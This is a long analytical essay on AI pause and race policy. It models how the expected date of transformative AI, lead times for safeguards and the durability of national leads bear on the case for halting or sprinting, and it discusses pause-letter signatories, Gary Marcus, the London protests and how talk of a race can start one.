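A pause helps only if the right people stop and somebody uses the time. In a comment on the pause letter at Daily Nous, Andrew Sepielli worried that only careful developers would heed the letter, which could put careless ones ahead. This would do more damage if the careless developers were a year from superintelligence than if they were thirty years away. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI, signed the July 2026 letter by AI company employees and warned in it that a slowdown has to be international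 and that a bad one could make things worse.

The surveillance Hodak describes would be a burden for as long as a ban lasted. If transformative AI were thirty years away and the safeguards needed ten, a government that banned training today would impose a decade of surveillance and gain nothing, since the safeguards would have been ready in time anyway. If the AI were two years away, the same ten-year ban would prevent it from arriving eight years before the safeguards were ready. The surveillance is the same in both cases, so whether it is acceptable depends largely on the third premise.

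### Importance and urgency

A measure is important if people should take it at some point, and urgent if taking it next year would be much worse than taking it this year. If engineers expect an old bridge to fail within fifty years, replacing it is important, but whether to close it this winter depends on the chance that it fails this winter.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments," the 2023 open letter, makes one claim that doesn't depend on the date of transformative AI and one that does. It says companies should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, a condition that would make as much sense in 2053. It also quotes OpenAI's remark that independent review might be important "at some point" before training future systems, and answers, "That point is now." A reader can accept the condition and still think the letter came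 decades too early.

Some proposals avoid the problem by tying a halt to what AI can do. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal signed by Nobel laureates and former heads of state, points out that companies have already written such rules for themselves. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, once a model reaches a critical level of skill at cyberattacks, the company will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Applying this rule doesn't require a forecast, but someone has to test the models and be able to stop the company. Governments that want to enforce such rules need to set up both the testing and the authority to order a halt before a model reaches the threshold, so the date still matters for their preparations.

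### What it costs to wait a year

Let *h* be the annual chance of arrival, the probability that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Let *L* be the lead time, the number of years needed to build safeguards once work on them starts. Suppose one person thinks *h* is 20 percent, which implies an average wait of five years, and another thinks it is 2 percent, which implies an average wait of fifty.

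Suppose a government could halt development completely. If it waits a year, the chance that the AI arrives during that year is *h*. The first person puts *h* at 20 percent and the second at 2 percent. Someone who gives the two views equal odds should put it at 11 percent, the average. A person who is unsure about the date in this way therefore has more than half as much reason for urgency as the first person.

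Starting work on safeguards is different, because they take *L* years to be ready. If the AI arrives within those years, there will be no safeguards whether work began now or a year later. If it arrives after year *L* + 1, the safeguards will be ready either way. The year's delay therefore matters only if the AI arrives in year *L* + 1, having not arrived in the first *L* years. The chance of this is *h*(1 − *h*)^*L*.

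| What a government puts off for a year | *h* = 20% | *h* = 2% | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting development | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| Starting safeguards, *L* = 5 years | 6.6% | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| Starting safeguards, *L* = 10 years | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Starting safeguards, *L* = 20 years | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

Someone who expects a long wait for transformative AI has only a tenth as much reason to want a halt this year as someone who expects it soon. But if safeguards take ten years, the two have nearly the same reason to want work on them to start. If safeguards take five years, the person who expects AI soon has between three and four times as much reason to hurry. Beyond about eleven years, the person who expects a long wait has more reason. Someone who thinks that *h* is 20 percent and that safeguards take twenty years is almost certain that the AI will come first, so starting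 a year earlier would probably make no difference.

In the same model, a halt can be important without being urgent. If safeguards take ten years, the chance that transformative AI arrives before they are ready is 1 − (1 − *h*)^10, where *h* is the chance of arrival in any given year. That chance is 89 percent when *h* is 20 percent and 18 percent when *h* is 2 percent. Even someone who expects a fifty-year wait therefore sees almost a one-in-five chance that a halt will be needed within the decade, and has good reason to want one available.

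All this assumes that the annual chance stays the same, although many people who expect AI soon think it is rising. If it is, a halt is less urgent this year than it would be at the average chance, and will be more urgent later. The argument also assumes that the halt works at once and lasts until the safeguards are ready, and that the safeguards take the same time whenever work begins, are useless until finished, and work perfectly afterwards. But half-built safeguards may help, and researchers may be unable to finish some safeguards until they can study more advanced systems.

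The percentages also measure the chance that a delay leaves people unprotected, not the chance that they die. If unprotected arrival led to catastrophe one time in ten, the chance of catastrophe would be a tenth of each figure in the table, but the comparison between the two people would stay the same.

### Short pauses and long lead times

The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months, while the calculation for a halt assumes one that lasts as long as necessary. A short pause works more like early preparation. If companies stop for a year while other people keep working on safeguards, the AI arrives a year later than it would have. The delay is enough only if the AI would otherwise have arrived in the last year before the safeguards were ready. With a lead time of ten years, the chance of this is 2.7 percent when *h* is 20 percent and 1.7 percent when *h* is 2 percent. People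 who disagree sharply about the date should therefore value a one-year pause more similarly than they usually do, as long as someone does the work on safeguards.

Lead time was a weak point of the letter. Another commenter at Daily Nous, Cecil Burrow, thought that the new regulators, audits and other safeguards its signers wanted would probably take six years. If he was right, a six-month pause would have covered about a twelfth of the time needed.

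The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because people are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group thinks the United States probably needs an international agreement. It wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about an agreement, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the group would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

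Lifland's group has also estimated the delay that smaller measures would produce. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are median estimates under the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model gains only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The figures come from the group's own model of an intelligence explosion, so anyone who doubts that AI will soon speed up research so dramatically has no reason to rely on them. If the model is right, these gains are still small compared with a lead time of many years.

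A pause also takes time to prepare. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter now signed by 1,386 AI company employees, says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole frontier deliberately. It asks for those tools, not for a pause now. One signer, Jasjeet Sekhon, adds in a comment that people need to build them "before we need them".

This is the argument for preparation, applied to the ability to pause. Suppose inspectors need three years to develop reliable ways of checking what happens inside data centres. A year's delay in starting then matters if transformative AI arrives in the fourth year. The chance of that is 10 percent when *h* is 20 percent and 1.9 percent when *h* is 2 percent. The table's 20 percent for a halt assumes that a government could order one tomorrow and make everyone obey, but the signers say no government can do that.

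### Signatories who did not expect doomsday

Many people who have asked for restraint did so for reasons that do not involve superintelligence. In spring 2023, Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to find out why people had signed the pause letter (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions from 143 emails and spoke personally with 21 signatories. Participants included computer scientists, law professors and chief executives on five continents.

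Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some did not want one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter but valued it as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market. Others wanted to alert regulators or to give companies an excuse to be cautious.

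All the signatories who responded thought AI was developing too fast, but their reasons varied. Most of those interviewed mentioned lost jobs. Several feared false information, cloned voices in kidnapping scams, or people becoming too attached to chatbots. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the treatment of the poorly paid workers abroad who screen disturbing material for technology companies. Exploited labour was also a main concern of the "Stochastic Parrots" authors, who had attacked the letter Winfield signed.

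A few did share the letter's concern with human survival. James Koppel, a software engineer, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it has even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity. His argument does not depend on a date. It is about whether to build the technology, so it would apply equally if the work took a century.

Struckman and Kupiec do not establish exactly how many signatories expected a catastrophe. They write that a large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter, but their wording could also mean only that fewer than a large majority did. Their questionnaire asked whether AGI was likely "within a lifetime", which is too long a period to show whether anyone believed transformative AI was imminent. The interviews took place after the letter had been publicly mocked for weeks, which may have encouraged signatories to distance themselves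 from its most dramatic lines.

People can also doubt that AI will cause extinction while expecting it to transform society soon. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, expected a larger change to jobs than any in human history. The interviews are therefore good evidence that people signed for many reasons, but weaker evidence that they signed without expecting a great and fairly rapid change.

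### Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who says extinction warnings have made AI companies richer, is a clearer case. He signed the pause letter in March 2023. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus said that he still did not think language models were close to AGI, but that they could "rip apart our social fabric" because companies were spreading unreliable systems so quickly and with so little regulation. He thought the letter was "too hypey" about imminent AGI and wrote that he had signed despite that reservation. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that he did not sign the one-sentence extinction statement released two months after the letter.

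Marcus had seen the pause letter only after its text was final. He would have preferred a proposal he had written a month earlier with Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament. They wanted a temporary ban on deploying AI widely, but not on research, until governments had a system like the one for medicines, in which developers show that a product is safe and release it in phases.

His position had changed little by September 2026. Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, writes that "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high". He fears AI-made pathogens, wars started by AI-generated disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure. He wants a pause in building "or at least deploying" AI that people can't trust, until companies make their systems reliable. He argues that people are giving too much power to machines that are too unreliable, and he denies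 that current or near-future machines are "too smart". Elsewhere he writes that superintelligence doesn't exist yet but presumably will eventually. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that Marcus warned in October that AI would cost lives and that companies could not be trusted to police themselves.

Marcus's call for a pause is urgent even if transformative AI is not imminent, because the systems he objects to are already in use. If a product does harm every month, waiting a year allows twelve more months of harm, whatever the value of *h*. Marcus can therefore agree on what to do with someone who expects AGI much sooner. He writes in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that Geoffrey Hinton probably thinks AGI is closer than he does, but that the two seem to be converging on what to do.

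They might not agree for long. If developers made AI thoroughly reliable, Marcus would have much less reason to want a pause, while Yudkowsky would probably want one even more, because a machine that was reliably good at research could help build a superintelligence. A ban on deployment alone would also satisfy Marcus more easily than it would Lifland, who mainly fears what companies do with their models internally before release.

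### A march with several causes

In late February 2026 an estimated 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. It was the largest protest against AI Britain had seen, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development and warns of human extinction, organised the march with Pull the Plug and other groups it describes as focusing on existing harms to society. Some marchers were picture-book illustrators who feared that AI was copying and replacing their work. Others complained about data centres' water use.

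Pull the Plug had existed for only a few months. Its founders, Harry Atkinson and Frieda Lurken, who also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion, want citizens' assemblies with the legal power to decide how companies develop AI. The group also backed protests against new data centres that weekend. Organisers at Global Action Plan said that Britain should build only the data centres it needs, with local people involved and without sacrificing the environment. An argument against data centres based on their use of electricity and water does not depend on AI becoming much more capable.

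In October the group published the essay in which Jones dismisses extinction warnings as criti-hype. Lurken is less dismissive, and told Transformer that both sides had good points and that people could discuss present harms alongside "less likely but very serious scenarios". So Pull the Plug's demands do not rely on a date or on the risk of extinction, though at least one of its founders takes that risk seriously.

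In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *AI safety* that people worried about ethics and people worried about superintelligence were already converging on slowing AI down, while barely speaking to each other. By 2026 some of them were campaigning together. The shared-premise claim is therefore wrong about many people who want restraint, though it remains fair to those who demand a halt this year because they believe superintelligence is near.

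### Pausing too early

An early pause could do less good than a later one and make the later one harder to get. Researchers who stopped to study GPT-4 for six months in 2023 would have learned less about the AI agents of 2026 than they could by studying those agents. Chip makers would have kept improving their products during the pause, so AI development might have jumped forward when it resumed. Voters who had accepted one pause and seen no disaster might also refuse another when the danger was greater.

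Waiting for the best moment is also risky, because nobody knows which year will be the last safe one, and companies will probably be harder to stop once they have larger revenues and more customers. A pause advocate who thinks *h* is 20 percent has little time to wait for better information. One who thinks it is 2 percent has a strong case for building the means to pause first and using them later.

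False alarms do harm even when nobody pauses. Jones complains that constant talk of catastrophe weakens people's judgement. When a new warning appears, Jones can't tell whether the danger is real or a company is about to sell shares. If many people react this way, exaggerated warnings will make it harder to warn them about the bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure that Jones does take seriously.

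An early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI partly withheld in 2019 because it feared that people would use it for fake news and spam. When the company released the full version that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", as Struckman and Kupiec note. Yet by 2023 several of their signatories considered AI-made misinformation one of the field's most urgent risks. The alarm over GPT-2 looks mistaken about the model itself, but less so about where the technology was heading.

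People can also read too much into a disaster that hasn't happened. Suppose that someone in spring 2023 gave equal odds to *h* being 20 percent and 2 percent, and that three years then passed without transformative AI. The chance of that was 0.8³, or 51 percent, on the first view and 0.98³, or 94 percent, on the second. By Bayes' rule, this person should now give the first view a probability of 0.51 ÷ (0.51 + 0.94), or about 35 percent. Their estimate of the chance of arrival in the following year falls from 11 percent to about 8. The three years are evidence for a later date, but they reduce the urgency of a halt by only about a quarter. The calculation also leaves out everything that AI learned to do in those years, which would push many people's estimates back up.

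Most people don't update their beliefs with Bayes' rule, so campaigners would be wise to consider how a warning will sound if nothing happens. Saying that a halt is needed now invites ridicule three years later. Campaigners can avoid this by saying that a halt is needed if a model can do a particular thing, though they would still invite ridicule if a model did it and turned out to be harmless.

The objection applies less to preparation. If a government trains inspectors and develops ways to check data centres in 2027, and transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2050, the government will have spent some money early and may have to replace some obsolete equipment, but it will not have asked anyone to stop work because of a danger that failed to appear.

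## What the case for a race needs, and whether the two fall together

Work on safeguards is worth starting whether transformative AI is five years away or fifty, but an immediate halt makes far more sense if it is five. The argument for a race also depends on an early date, and on several other things being true.

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define racing as letting the wish to build AGI before anyone else drive most decisions about frontier AI. A racing country avoids anything that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. Its government needs roughly these five premises:

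1. Transformative AI is near.
2. Whoever builds it first gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. A rival could get there first.
4. Speed now changes who wins.
5. The winner can control what it has built.

People dispute all five, but each has prominent defenders. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee whose essays helped popularize the race argument, wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that China "isn't at all out of the game yet". On the need for speed now, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that there is "only a limited period of time to set the conditions of the competition". On control, Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody yet knows how to control machines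 much smarter than people, but calls this "a solvable problem".

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, seems willing to race without being sure that AI can be controlled. Lawfare quotes him as saying of military AI that "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But he may have been thinking of drones that make mistakes, and a general could reasonably accept unreliable drones while still fearing a machine takeover.

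### What the first country would win

Race advocates usually have in mind what Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, which means being far enough ahead, in technology and otherwise, to take over the world. AI that powerful may be possible but still far off. Even a country that could build it soon might do better not to try, because its rivals would react. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz treats these as separate claims and complains that people usually debate only whether to race and take the rest for granted.

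Being much stronger than an opponent is not always enough. Mateusz points out that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but still failed to impose the governments it wanted. A more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where a small group with Stone Age tools has driven visitors away. This is weaker evidence, because nobody has had much reason to conquer the island.

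Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the size of the lead may matter more than who is first. On a hypothetical scale of AI ability, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate a country at level 15 but not one at level 29. Keeping a rival fifteen levels behind would be hard, because the rival could train its own models on the leading model's answers, which is known as distillation, or steal that model. AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security in 2025, while holding off the best-funded spies takes level 5. A rival that couldn't catch up might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

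The case for a race also depends on where military AI comes from. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) considers two possibilities. If armies can easily adapt commercial AI, it will spread quickly and the first country to use it will gain little. If they can't, early leaders may keep their advantage longer.

An intelligence explosion could put the leading country far ahead within months, before its rivals had time to copy or steal its technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such fast progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and that a country that had lost control would have no advantage over its rivals.

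### How much of a lead survives

Suppose a country sprints this year, gets ahead, and then returns to its usual pace while others catch up. Let *d* be the share of the lead that it loses each year, and let *h* again be the annual chance of arrival. If transformative AI arrives in year *n*, the share of the lead still left is (1 − *d*)^*n*. The chance of arrival in that year is *h*(1 − *h*)^(*n* − 1). Multiplying the two and adding up the results for every year gives the share that the country can expect to have left when the AI arrives:

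*h*(1 − *d*) / (1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*))

| Share of the lead lost each year | *h* = 20% | *h* = 2% | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 17% | 2% | 9% |
| A tenth | 64% | 15% | 40% |

Amodei judged that a new model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had come close to American models seven to ten months older. If a nine-month lead shrinks by half each year, someone who puts *h* at 20 percent can expect about six weeks of it to be left when the AI arrives, and someone who puts *h* at 2 percent can expect about five days. If the lead shrinks by only a tenth each year, the figures are nearly six months and about six weeks.

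The case for racing therefore requires that leads last, as well as that AI arrives soon. Someone who expects AI soon but thinks leads fade quickly has about as little reason to race as someone who thinks leads last but expects a long wait. For half the lead to survive on average, *d* can be no higher than *h*/(1 + *h*), which is about 17 percent a year when *h* is 20 percent and 2 percent when *h* is 2 percent.

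Nobody has a good measure of *d*, and Amodei's own figures could support either a high or a low value. He guesses that better methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability to about a quarter each year. A follower who learned those methods could match a $1 billion model for $250 million a year later, so a lead in methods probably fades fast. But he adds that companies spend the savings on still better models, which will need millions of chips. A lead in chips should last longer, because a chip factory takes years to build, far longer than it can take for a method to leak.

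A lead might also grow. If AI helped the leader's researchers enough to increase its lead by a tenth each year, someone who put *h* at 20 percent would expect the lead to be 1.8 times its original size when transformative AI arrived. Amodei describes something like this when he writes that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", though he calls it only a possibility and says it is unclear whether American dominance would last. The effect would probably become strong only once AI could do much of the research itself. A country that expected this to take decades would do better to save its money and spend it heavily near the end.

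The calculation could understate the value of a sprint if being first by a single day were enough to win, though luck could easily overturn a lead of a few days. Mateusz makes a similar point about long races, in which chance and unforeseen events have more time to affect who finishes first.

### What the rival would do

Even a lasting lead may not be worth racing for if the rival would otherwise have held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with payoffs that race advocates might accept, then lower two of them. The table shows what "you" receive, and higher numbers are better.

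| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

With the original payoffs, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both sides race because hurried development raises the risk of a catastrophe, including nuclear war. They lower the payoff for racing alone because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone.

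They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With their lowered numbers it is no longer strictly dominant, but it still leads to the same outcome as holding back if the rival holds back, and a better one if the rival races. A government with no influence over its rival might therefore as well race. They answer that governments do have influence, because a rival is less likely to race against a government that holds back, and that co-operation brings further benefits.

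The influence doesn't have to be very strong. If the rival is certain to race when you do, racing has a payoff of 1. Holding back has a payoff of 3 if the rival follows your example and 0 if it doesn't, so it is the better choice if the chance that the rival follows is above one in three. The payoffs are meant only to rank the outcomes, so one in three is not an estimate, but it shows that the disagreement is about how likely the rival is to follow.

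China's intentions therefore matter, and the public evidence suggests that it was not racing to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to get there before the United States. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an analysis according to which the stronger versions of the race story are largely a Western fiction and the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies. However, a secret programme would look much the same from outside, and the race argument needs only a rival that could get there first, whatever it intends now.

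The case for a race also requires that it matter a great deal who wins. In a hypothetical example, a victory for your own country scores 100 and a loss of human control scores 0. Sprinting raises your chance of beating the rival from 50 to 70 percent, but also raises the chance that the winner loses control from 10 to 25 percent. If the rival's victory scores 10, sprinting has an expected score of about 55 and holding back about 50. If it scores 60, sprinting has an expected score of 66 and holding back 72. Sprinting is the better choice only if the rival's victory scores below about 33. Two people can therefore agree about when transformative AI will arrive and about every risk in this example, and still disagree about racing because one fears the rival's victory more.

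*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on years of running Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about an AI race. The game's organisers, who live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, write that running it has made them more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. They consider that far better than a global catastrophe. Their players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, but this is evidence of how the players imagined China, and the Chinese government might behave quite differently.

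### Near or distant, controllable or not

To judge whether the cases for a halt and a sprint both depend on AI arriving soon, it helps to also consider whether AI can be controlled. In the table, "controllable" means that whoever builds the AI could keep it under control when it arrives.

| Transformative AI is | Case for halting now | Case for sprinting now |
|---|---|---|
| Near and controllable | Weak, unless the winner would misuse it | Strong if leads last and the rival would race anyway |
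| Near and uncontrollable | Strong if the rival can be made to stop too | Self-defeating, because the winner loses control as well |
| Distant and controllable | Weak | Weak, because most of the lead will be gone |
| Distant and uncontrollable | Weak now, though a halt may be needed later | Weak, and success would bring the danger nearer |

If transformative AI is far off, there is much less reason either to halt development immediately or to race to build it. To that extent, critics are right that pause advocates and people who want to race both rely on the belief that it is coming soon.

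But showing that transformative AI is near would not support both a halt and a race. People who agree on when it will arrive can still disagree about which policy to pursue, because they disagree about whether anyone can control the AI or about what a rival would do. Politicians who accept that transformative AI is near therefore still don't know which policy to adopt.

If transformative AI is near and nobody can control it, even a selfish government has no reason to hurry, because it gains nothing by building the AI before its rivals do. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly", however hard everyone appears to be racing.

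People may race anyway if they believe that nobody can stop the others. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the heads of AI companies see that "they are a few years away from building something they are scared of" (transcript on openparliament.ca). He thinks they want something to defuse the race but generally don't believe this is possible. He thinks they are wrong, because governments could slow everyone down by restricting the supply of advanced chips. He and the executives disagree about whether a halt can bind everyone, and learning that the AI will arrive earlier or later would not settle that.

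In practice, nobody knows whether the first such AI will be controllable. Aschenbrenner's best argument addresses this uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues quote him saying that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could use part of its lead to make the AI safe, so racing now would make it possible to slow down later. This argument would be persuasive if the lead were long and the remaining safety work short. But with a nine-month lead that halves every year, the person who puts *h* at 20 percent can expect only about six weeks for safety work, which is very little if safeguards take years.

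Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a leader would use its lead that way. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is properly aligned. They add that China might start a war before the United States finished, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. An AI that obeyed its owner perfectly would make that last danger worse, so the case for a race isn't clear even if transformative AI is near and controllable.

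A country can lengthen its lead by denying its rival chips, without bringing transformative AI any nearer, and it can slow its own companies at the same time. Amodei can therefore ask for both chip controls and slower progress at the frontier without contradicting himself. The controls are meant to help the country win a race, but the rival may see them as an attack and try harder, which would help to start that race.

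### A contest without a finish line

Early work on safeguards keeps much of its value if transformative AI is decades away, and so does competition to use ordinary AI well.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the countries that gained the most power from earlier general-purpose technologies were the ones that spread them widely through their economies, and that these were not always the countries that led in invention. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but in Ding's account the United States rose to the top largely because it trained many more ordinary engineers, who could put new machinery to use across the economy.

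If AI follows this pattern, governments that rush to build the most powerful model may be pursuing the wrong goal. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) likewise compares AI with electricity and the combustion engine, and expects broad competition in many fields rather than a two-way contest between the United States and China. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the policy researcher Verity Harding says that AI has no "finish line" after which any nation can be said to have won.

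A country that adopts AI well benefits at once and every year after, so it doesn't need to guess when transformative AI will come. Its lead probably fades slowly, because it depends on trained people and reorganised firms, which are harder to steal than a model. Safety rules may even help, since hospitals and banks are more likely to use systems they can trust.

Ding sharply criticizes the other view in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, where he compares Anthropic's policy papers and Amodei's essays to religious dogma and says they show "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence". The history he describes is a good reason to doubt that being first will be decisive. But the pattern he finds might not hold if AI took over the work of adoption, because the country that built it first might then also be the first to adopt it widely.

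Some accelerationists want AI for its benefits, so their argument doesn't require a rival. If AI would save a million lives a year, getting it a year earlier would save about a million lives, whether that meant 2030 instead of 2031 or 2060 instead of 2061. This argument depends much less on an early date than the race argument does, and it doesn't require a lasting lead. It does require that people can control AI, because the benefits would be lost if AI killed the people using it.

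### How talk of a race can start one

So far *h* has been a fact about the world that people try to guess. But people's guesses can also change it.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treat talk of a race as a risk in its own right, alongside an actual race. They discuss whether the talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They accept that the talk had some basis, since research groups were already competing for a small number of skilled people and countries such as China had announced that they wanted to lead the world in AI.

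Belief that transformative AI is near can bring it nearer by attracting money. Belsunces Gonçalves describes how hype makes an opportunity seem about to disappear, so that investors hurry to commit their money. The money pays for chips and researchers, which speeds up progress.

The belief can also attract rivals, because a government that hears its opponent describe AI as the key to world power has a reason to start its own programme. Mateusz compares this to the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which drove the Soviet Union to build nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold, even if China isn't racing now. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* calls the result "a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition".

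Talk of a race also helps companies and officials argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". Developers with fewer tests to pass can release their models sooner.

Even a modest effect would matter. If the extra money and competition raised *h* from 2 to 4 percent, the chance of transformative AI within ten years would rise from 18 to 34 percent. Safeguards that take ten years to develop would be almost twice as likely to be finished too late.

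Belief can't make a technology work. Alchemists had rich patrons for centuries and never made gold from lead. If AI disappoints its investors, they may withdraw their money and set the field back, as they did in earlier slumps known as "AI winters". Believing that transformative AI is near can therefore delay it as well as hasten it, although investors were still funding AI in 2026.

Widespread belief could also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues suggest that political leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it. Persuading those leaders that superintelligence is real and near gives them a stronger reason to regulate it, but also makes them more likely to consider a first strike.

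All this supports part of the critics' charge even if transformative AI is near. People who correctly say that AI is about to become enormously powerful can help it get there before anyone is ready, just as depositors who correctly hear that a bank is short of cash can bring it down by rushing to withdraw their money. The companies receive the extra money whether or not the forecast is true, and the forecaster may profit too. Lawfare points out that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis.

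The self-fulfilling effect supports only part of the charge. It weakens the claim that the warnings are inflated, because a forecast that helps to make itself true is harder to call exaggerated. It also doesn't show why people make the forecasts.

It also fits some messages better than others. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular among US policymakers after ChatGPT appeared: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate the world. People who warn of extinction often share the first two but reject the third, because they think the AI would dominate everyone, including its builders. A government that believed their whole warning would have no reason to race. But the people who give it have little control over which parts a government believes, and a government might race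 harder if it believed only the part about AI's power.
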